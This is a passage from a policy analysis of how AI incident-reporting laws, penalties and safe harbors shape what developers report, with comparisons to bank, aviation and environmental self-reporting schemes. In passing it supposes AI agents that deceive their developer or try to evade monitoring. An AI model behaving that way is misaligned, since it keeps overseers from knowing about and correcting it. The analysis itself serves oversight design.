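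The result depends on the company wanting officials to see its serious reports first. If a serious report is about its own model and a quick response would cost the company $100,000, it will use its marks on other reports. The limit could then help it hide the incident, because officials would reasonably assume that an unmarked report could wait. Limits on urgent marks are therefore a remedy for defensive reporting, but they could make dumping easier.

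Officials who suspect dumping could instead set a quota for their own responses. They would decide in advance how many reports to treat as urgent, then choose the ones that looked most serious on all the evidence. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) shows mathematically that such quotas remain the best policy for a decision maker who doesn't know what an informant wants or what information it can obtain. Officials would still need reports detailed enough to compare.

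### When there are more emergencies than marks

A fixed monthly limit on how many reports a company may mark as emergencies fails when a month has more emergencies than the limit allows. If a company averages 10 emergencies a month, occurring independently, and may mark 10 reports, it will have too few marks in about 42% of months, and about 12.5% of its emergencies will go unmarked over time. The unmarked share would be about 37% with an average of one emergency and a limit of one, and about 1.3% with an average of 1,000 and a limit of 1,000.

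Jackson and Sonnenschein acknowledge that a limit sometimes forces people to make false statements, and rely on a large number of reports to make this rare. Critical safety incidents will probably be far too infrequent for that. They may also occur in clusters. A new way to bypass a model's safeguards could cause 30 emergencies in one month, leaving 20 unmarked when officials most need to know about them.

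A running balance would let a company save marks from quiet months for later. In *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, Guo and Hörner (2015) studied a person who always wants help but doesn't always need it, and a provider who can never check whether the need is real. Their best policy gives the person a balance of requests that can be used with "no questions asked". Each request reduces the balance by one, and the provider also adjusts it when the person declines help. Guo and Hörner suggest that hospitals could use the idea to ration nurses' responses to patients' alarms.

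Their policy works well for a while but always ends badly, with the person either receiving help every time or never receiving it again. A safety authority could hardly ignore a company's emergencies forever because the company had used up its balance. Guo and Hörner expect the best policy to differ if the provider can check whether help was needed, and officials who investigate an incident usually can.

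The authority could therefore return a mark whenever officials confirm that the report deserved it. If a company marks 30 reports in a bad month and officials confirm 27, it loses only three marks. If all 30 arrive before officials have checked any, the authority could let the company use more marks than it has and charge a fee for each extra mark that proves unjustified. A company that started with 10 marks and used 30 on trivial reports would lose all 10 and pay 20 fees.

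A company should still have to file every report the law requires, with or without a mark. The limit on marks would affect only the order in which officials read the reports. Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death would have to be exempt from the limit, so that no company hesitates over a 24-hour warning to save a mark.

Laboratory evidence supports the basic idea behind Jackson and Sonnenschein's limit. In Engelmann and Grimm's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints* (2006), people played a simple voting game in which only they knew how much they cared about each decision. Players matched with random partners overwhelmingly exaggerated how much they cared. Under the limit, players achieved nearly all of the possible gains.

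But the participants in that experiment wanted to win the votes they cared about most, so it doesn't show how a company that wants to hide its worst incident would behave. Another voting experiment, *Flip a coin or vote*, found that the best rule in theory was less reliable in practice than simple majority voting. An authority should therefore try a limit on a small scale first, and compare the marked reports with a random sample of unmarked ones.

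### How the AI penalties compare with revenue

In California, only large developers face state penalties for not reporting. The $500 million revenue threshold for large developers includes the revenue of affiliated companies, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so a small laboratory owned by a large technology company would count as large. The maximum penalty is less than an hour's revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year.

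Amendments to California's SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an Assembly analysis. New York also cut its maximums by 90%. They had originally been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An article in the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the remaining stakes "modest".

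The earlier example of the company with 1,000,000 sessions a month illustrates what the cuts could mean. If a fine is the company's only deterrent, officials find eight serious cases a month with a $1 million fine, 17 with $3 million, 30 with $10 million and 45 with $30 million, which is almost as many as the example allows. The exact numbers depend on invented assumptions, but they suggest that New York's original maximum for repeat violations was much closer to a useful level than the current one.

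The table applies the same assumptions to other possible losses, treating each as the company's only reason to report.

| Loss if officials discover a missed case | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $10 billion in revenue | Likely failure in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million: state maximum, first violation | 0.2% | 0.01% | Severe under-reporting |
| $3 million: New York or Illinois maximum, later violation | 0.6% | 0.03% | Under-reporting |
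| EU maximum: 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 3% | 3% ($300 million) | Mild under-reporting for the smaller developer, over-reporting for the larger |
| $100 million: FRONTIER Act maximum after 100 days | 20% | 1% | Over-reporting |
| $1 billion: a very large lawsuit over a failure to report | 200% | 10% | Severe over-reporting |

All the official penalties are maximums, and regulators may impose much less. A $300 million fine that nobody expects the European Commission to impose would have little effect on reporting. The European row of the table also depends heavily on company size, so the same rule could produce too few reports from one developer and too many from another.

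### The effect of private lawsuits

Private lawsuits could cost a developer far more than a state fine. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, counts property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, but the maximum penalty for hiding the incident that caused it is $1 million. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their reporting laws, according to Wilson Sonsini. California has no comparable bar, although only the Attorney General can seek the law's penalties, and it lets covered employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. Victims may also be able to sue under ordinary injury law.

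A large potential lawsuit doesn't necessarily encourage reporting. If victims would win $1 billion whether or not the developer had told officials, the lawsuit gives the developer no reason to report. If a report would help victims discover whom to sue, the lawsuit even gives the developer a reason not to report. The state laws reduce this risk by keeping reports out of public records, but a court might still order the developer to hand over its own copy.

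Lawsuits encourage reporting most clearly when victims sue a company for failing to report. The suits against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting include this complaint, since the company had banned the shooter's account without telling the police. A developer that fears similar suits could reasonably report far more customers than the police can investigate.

When a model deceives its developer inside the company, there may be no victims to sue. The fine is then the main legal penalty for not reporting the incident, and it is small in the American state laws. The same developer could therefore report too many of its customers and too few of its own models. A high total number of reports would be weak evidence that officials were hearing about the incidents outsiders are least likely to discover.

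### Penalties for misleading reports

A company can also report an incident in a way that hides its importance, for example by describing a model's attempt to evade monitoring as a software fault. All three state laws ban false or misleading statements, with the same maximum penalties as for failing to report. California's ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and Illinois has a similar exception, according to Clark Hill. The bans cover statements about catastrophic risk, so they would probably apply to an incident report that misled officials about that risk.

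Equal penalties for silence and for misleading officials may make a misleading report the cheapest choice. For the grave incident in the earlier example, an honest report costs the company $120,000, and silence costs $50,000 on average. A misleading report costs $20,000 to prepare, and it may reassure officials enough to reduce the chance of discovery to 1%. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, its expected cost is then only $30,000. The honest report would be the cheapest of the three only if the penalty exceeded $2.4 million for silence and $10 million for misleading officials.

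Such a large penalty could deter companies from reporting early, since the first account of an incident often contains mistakes. The good-faith exception reduces this risk, because a company that corrects an honest mistake should have little to fear. But it also protects vague wording that a company can defend as caution, so officials would need the original logs to tell honest reports from evasive ones. Penalties for misleading statements also do little to prevent large numbers of weak reports, because a weak report can be accurate.

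### Penalties for executives

The penalty section of SB 53 (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*) applies to the developer and doesn't mention individual executives. But the person who sets an alarm threshold may gain from cutting costs now and leave before anyone discovers a missed case. Arlen and Kraakman point out that managers of publicly held companies bear much of the burden of monitoring but don't directly pay the company's penalties.

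FinCEN's $450,000 penalty against Michael LaFontaine shows that American authorities can act against individuals under bank law, but not whether such penalties change behavior. If an executive expects a $100,000 bonus for reducing the number of alerts and a 5% chance of a $450,000 penalty, the expected penalty is only $22,500. Losing a career might be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

Personal penalties could also cause over-reporting. The company pays for the analysts and lawyers, but the executive pays the personal fine, so the executive has reason to approve a report even when the evidence is weak. In the reporting rule, c (the cost of a report) is close to zero for the executive, so even a small personal penalty could lead to a flood of reports.

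Legislators could reduce this risk by penalizing executives for particular decisions instead of for every missed case. LaFontaine's case partly followed this approach. FinCEN emphasized that subordinates and regulators had warned about the alert caps and that LaFontaine had not done enough. An AI executive could likewise face a penalty for ignoring test results or approving a report known to be misleading, but not for an honest mistake about a difficult session.

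Penalties that depend on what executives knew may encourage them to avoid knowing, for example by asking employees not to put warnings in writing. Arlen argues that corporate law should require directors to adopt systems that detect misconduct and report it to them, which would trigger their duty to stop it. At an AI developer, such a system could send the results of every below-threshold test directly to the board. Directors could then no longer claim they didn't know what the monitor missed, and an executive who canceled the tests would have to explain why.

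## When does protection from liability improve reports, and when does it invite dumping?

Besides penalizing silence, a law can encourage reporting through a safe harbor, which protects a company from some liability if it reports under stated conditions. Those conditions matter because a rule that protects trivial reports as much as serious ones can encourage companies to report everything.

### Four kinds of protection

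| Protection | Cost to the company that it lowers | Failure it could worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Bad publicity, lost customers, and lawsuits by people who would learn of the incident from the report | Under-reporting, because outsiders can't check whether the company reported what they saw |
| Bar on using the report as evidence | Fines and damages that officials or victims could prove with the report | Dumping, if a company can keep damaging facts out of court by putting them in a report |
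| Reduced penalty | The fine for the incident itself | Over-reporting of minor violations, which are cheap to confess |
| Full immunity | All legal liability for the incident | Dumping, along with less effort to prevent incidents |

Confidentiality, a bar on using the report as evidence and a reduced penalty all lower d, the additional cost of reporting a serious case. In the earlier example of a grave incident, a report cost $20,000 to prepare and led to another $100,000 in consequences, while silence cost $50,000 on average. The company would report only if protection removed at least $70,000 of those consequences. Confidentiality might achieve that if the company mainly feared bad publicity, but not if it mainly feared a fine.

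Full immunity can change the company's behavior much more. Suppose the victims of an incident could win $1 billion whether or not the developer had reported it. The $1 million fine is then the only incentive to report, and the developer sends about 12 reports a month. Now suppose any report, however weak, cancels the $1 billion liability. The developer now risks that liability on every session it doesn't report, so it sends about 25,000 reports a month. Officials reading a random sample find three or four serious cases instead of eight. Immunity from a large liability therefore has much the same effect as a very large fine for failing to report.

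### Banks and the customers they report

American banks have had immunity since 1992, but only from civil lawsuits over their reports. This mostly protects them from customers who say a report harmed them. It didn't protect U.S. Bank from penalties for its own failures.

Palmer Stoutt was one such customer. The First Circuit's *Stoutt v. Banco Popular De Puerto Rico* (2003) describes how, in 1995, he deposited a $300,000 check from an account without enough money to cover it, and sent the money to a broker who turned out to be running a scam. Banco Popular told the FBI that Stoutt might have committed fraud. A grand jury indicted him, but prosecutors dropped the charges a few months later, and he sued the bank for malicious prosecution and defamation.

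The court ruled for the bank. The law protected the disclosure of "any possible violation", and the judges declined to add a good-faith requirement. Congress had removed one from an earlier draft, and the judges thought that testing a bank's honesty would expose more banks to trials. Another federal appeals court had required good faith, but most courts treat the protection as unqualified, according to FinCEN's *Federal Court Reaffirms Protections For Financial Institutions Filing Suspicious Activity Reports*. The government can still punish a bank for a deliberately false report.

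This immunity makes weak reports cheaper in particular, because they are the ones most likely to accuse an innocent person. If e is the average cost of lawsuits after a mistaken report, a bank without immunity reports when:

p > (c + e)/(qF + e)

Suppose a report costs the bank $1,000, a mistaken one costs another $4,000 in lawsuits, and silence about a real crime costs $100,000 on average. Without immunity, the bank reports customers with more than a 4.8% chance of being guilty. Immunity removes the lawsuit cost and lowers the cutoff to 1%. The growth in weak bank reports fits this prediction, but fear of fines would also have increased them, and the national totals don't show how much of the growth came from each.

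An AI developer that reports its users is in a similar position. Immunity would reduce its fear of a lawsuit from someone like the Brazilian farmer, and would probably lead to more referrals, including mistaken ones. It would have little effect on reports about the developer's own models, because those reports usually contain no accusations against anyone outside the company.

### Pilots and the 10-day deadline

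Aviation has a more demanding scheme. Since the 1970s, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns with their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents.

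If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it won't impose a fine or suspend a license if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

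If the same "should have" rule applied to AI developers, a company couldn't extend its deadline by leaving an alert unopened. The protection also excludes crimes and accidents. NASA forwards those reports to the relevant agencies with the reporter's name attached, so a pilot can't escape responsibility for a crash by reporting it.

The scheme probably encourages pilots to report small mistakes, since a short form can save them from a suspension. That does less harm than many weak reports would do at an AI incident office, because NASA is looking for patterns, and 50 reports about the same confusing runway are useful evidence. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), NASA has received more than two million reports, which have included safety information unavailable elsewhere.

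The model did not work as well for railroads, though. When the Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar program, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that it would suit AI either, because developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Anonymity would also be harder to provide, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a description of an escaped agent could easily identify which one it came from. A pilot's report is harder to trace, since thousands of other pilots might have made the same mistake.

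### Polluters that report themselves

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy is closer to what an AI law would need, because companies use it to report their own violations. It grew out of complaints about the significant fines faced by companies that had audited themselves and found violations regulators might never have detected (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*). Several states responded by letting companies keep their audits out of court, while the EPA offered lower penalties.

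The EPA's penalties have two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one to recover what the company gained by breaking the rules. A company that meets all nine conditions of the EPA's Audit Policy pays nothing for seriousness, though the EPA can still recover the gain. A company that found the violation by chance, instead of through an audit or a compliance system, gets a 75% reduction in the part for seriousness if it meets the other eight conditions. In both cases the EPA generally won't recommend criminal prosecution of the company.

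The conditions in the EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) prevent several tactics described in earlier sections. The company must disclose within 21 days of when any employee first has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. It must normally correct the violation within 60 days, repair any harm and act to prevent a repeat, so it can't report the problem and leave officials to deal with it. It must come forward before a regulator or another outsider would probably have found the violation, and it must not hide or destroy evidence. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm or may have posed an imminent and substantial danger.

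By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Most of the violations were minor, and Pfaff and Sanchirico found that more than 90% concerned reporting and record-keeping. They speculate that some companies were using minor disclosures as "red herrings" to discourage inspections or distract regulators from larger problems. That would be a form of dumping, but the cost of corrections could also explain the pattern. A missing form is cheap to correct, while a serious violation may require expensive equipment, so even a company with nothing to hide would find the policy most attractive for minor cases.

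Lower penalties also seem to have worked alongside enforcement instead of replacing it. Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced inspections or enforcement action. Gara and colleagues found similar behavior among inspected Italian banks. A safe harbor for AI developers might therefore attract few reports if nobody audited them.

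The evidence on whether companies that confessed really policed themselves is mostly encouraging. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had shifted their enforcement away from these companies, and the results suggest that, on average, these companies deserved the lighter treatment.

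In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records. They found no such improvement at facilities with worse compliance histories. Companies also chose whether to disclose, so some may have been improving already. Officials should be cautious about reducing their scrutiny of a developer with a poor record just because it has started to report its own violations.

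### What the AI laws protect now

Before California passed SB 53, Governor Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice on AI policy. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), notes that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. It suggests that reporting systems may work better "when combined with safe harbors or other incentives to report". It also recommends starting with a narrow set of reportable harms, because overly broad criteria have sometimes buried useful reports in other fields.

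The report makes the case for developer safe harbors in only part of a sentence. Its detailed proposal is for a different safe harbor, for independent researchers who test AI models. Other evidence that liability discourages reporting comes mainly from individuals. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't order the reports' release. Companies may respond differently, and people don't always act as they say they will in surveys.

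SB 53 keeps developers' reports confidential but gives developers little other protection. It keeps the reports out of public records and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing them with other agencies. A developer may also amend a report as it learns more. But an honest report could show that a large developer broke its own safety framework, and nothing in SB 53 stops the Attorney General from using that report to seek a penalty. The law has no barrier between Cal OES, which receives the reports, and the Attorney General like the one between NASA and the FAA.

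Moran's federal bill would go much further, because it would bar the use of a report against the company that sent it even if the company never fixed the problem. A developer could report a dangerous flaw, leave it in place, and force officials to find other evidence before acting.

A badly designed duty can also discourage companies from looking for danger. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what a risk assessment reveals, and no law sets minimum standards for the assessment, the company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. California's quarterly summaries have some of this weakness. They cover "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer whose own framework doesn't require such assessments could skip them and have nothing to summarize.

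Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine their reports and remove their names, so nobody suffers for finding a problem. Anonymous reports would help show how often agents evade their monitors. But officials couldn't ask an anonymous company for its logs, and they couldn't tell whether one company had sent most of the weak reports, as NCMEC could with Amazon.

### A conditional safe harbor

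Legislators could combine the more useful parts of these schemes in a safe harbor with six clauses:

1. It covers only incidents that the company describes individually, with the transcript or log for each.
2. The company ranks the incidents in each filing by severity, after its analysts have read those with the highest monitor scores.
3. The company states how many sessions its systems handled, how many the monitor checked, what alarm threshold it used, and whether any of these changed since its last filing.
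4. The company files by the legal deadline, which starts when any employee has, or should have, a reasonable basis for believing that an incident occurred. It then contains the danger and takes steps to prevent a repeat.
5. In return, officials keep the filing confidential and waive fines for any violations it reveals, provided that the incident injured nobody and caused no serious damage. Victims keep their right to sue.
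6. The company loses protection for the whole filing if it knew about a serious incident and left it out, ranked it below trivial ones or described it misleadingly.

Amazon's reports would have failed the first clause because they included neither the image nor its location. The ranking lets officials read the highest-ranked reports first instead of sampling, so extra weak reports do much less harm. The monitoring figures show officials where to look for missing reports, though officials would need audits to verify the figures.

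Liability protection for AI developers' reports should leave out one condition of the EPA's Audit Policy, which doesn't cover violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. A large California developer must follow its own safety framework, so if it committed in that framework to monitoring agents, the same exclusion could deny protection for everything it found that way. The developer would then have a reason to commit to less monitoring.

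The last clause would need careful wording. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach reporting. Some companies didn't report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. An AI company might similarly argue that it didn't "know" about an incident because no executive had read an analyst's conclusion, so the law should treat what the analyst knew as known to the company.

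The threat of losing protection for a whole filing can deter a company from hiding an incident, but only if officials discover hidden incidents reasonably often. Suppose a company would save $100,000 by hiding a grave incident, and its filing contains 12 other incidents on which protection is worth $50,000 each. If officials discovered the hidden incident, the company would lose $600,000 in protection. That loss alone makes hiding the incident unprofitable only if the chance of discovery is more than one in six.

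### Three companies under the safe harbor

The first test is how protection applies to a company that reports late. An analyst concludes on March 1 that an agent deceived the company, but the company doesn't tell officials until May 15. It has missed the deadline and loses full protection. But if it gained nothing by reporting late, it might never report at all.

With the earlier figures (a 5% chance of discovery, a $1 million fine and $20,000 to prepare a report), the company will confess only if the fine for a late report is below $30,000. If audits raised the chance of discovery to 50%, officials could raise that fine to almost $480,000. The safe harbor should therefore include a reduced fine for late reports, which officials can increase as audits improve. A company that reports only after a journalist calls should pay the full fine.

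Companies would gain much less from dumping if immunity depended on ranking incidents honestly by severity than they do under unconditional immunity. Suppose a company files 25,000 incidents to hide one in which its own model deceived it. If it ranks that incident first, officials read it immediately and the company has wasted its money on the other 24,999. If it ranks the incident 14,000th, it risks losing protection for everything in the filing, and officials could use its own severity ratings to prove that it knew the incident was more serious. A company that reports 25,000 incidents out of caution and ranks them honestly keeps its protection, because officials can ignore the bottom of the list.

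The best tactic left to a company that dumps reports is to avoid finding out which incident is serious. Analysts must therefore read the highest-scoring incidents before the company ranks them. The tactic could still work for an incident the monitor scored low, and the safe harbor does not adequately address that case.

An honest company with a poor monitor should keep its protection, but only for what it reports. For example, the company with its threshold at 4.4 catches eight serious sessions and misses 92. It describes all eight, ranks them correctly and discloses its threshold. Officials waive fines for the eight and can see from the monitoring figures that they should audit the company. Not knowing about the other 92 doesn't count as hiding them, but the company gets no protection for them either. If it improves its monitor, it can report more of them and gain safe harbor protection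 for those, which partly offsets the cost of finding them.

Officials would have to avoid fining the company just for disclosing a high threshold, or other companies would disclose less. They could order it to improve the monitor and penalize it if it refused. However, the company would not be honest if it had set the threshold at 4.4 after its own tests showed what the monitor would miss.

### What happens to victims' claims?

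The main objection to safe harbors is that they can hurt victims. In Stoutt's case, the First Circuit accepted that some wrongs "will go unredressed" under the banks' immunity. The EPA opposed state laws that kept companies' audits secret, partly because people harmed by a violation couldn't see evidence of what caused it or how far the damage had spread.

The conditional safe harbor leaves victims' claims intact, but a right to sue is of little use to someone who doesn't know what happened. Confidentiality should therefore cover the filing but not the facts behind it. Bank law makes a similar distinction. According to FinCEN, a court can't make a bank hand over a suspicious activity report, but it can generally order the release of the ordinary business records behind the report. Under a similar rule, a victim of an AI incident could obtain the session logs. The law could also require the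 developer to notify anyone it knows was injured in the incident.

But notifying victims makes reporting much more expensive. Suppose an incident injures people with claims worth $10 million. If the company reports it and the victims sue successfully, it pays the $10 million plus $20,000 for the report. If it stays silent and outsiders discover 5% of such incidents, the claims cost it $500,000 on average. The fine for silence would have to be about $190 million to make reporting cheaper than staying silent.

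Canceling the claims would remove that problem, but the victims would bear their own losses and the company would have less reason to prevent the next incident. It could also produce the flood of 25,000 reports. A better solution is to make it riskier for the company to stay silent. If the chance of discovery were 80%, as it might be when many people are hurt, a fine of about $2.5 million would be enough. That is within the $3 million maximum New York and Illinois set for repeat violations, but above their $1 million maximum for a first violation.

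Officials can offer more protection from liability when nobody has been hurt, because there are usually no injury claims to preserve. The clearest example is an AI agent that deceives its developer without causing damage. Waiving the developer's fine takes nothing from a victim, and officials might never learn of the deception without a report.
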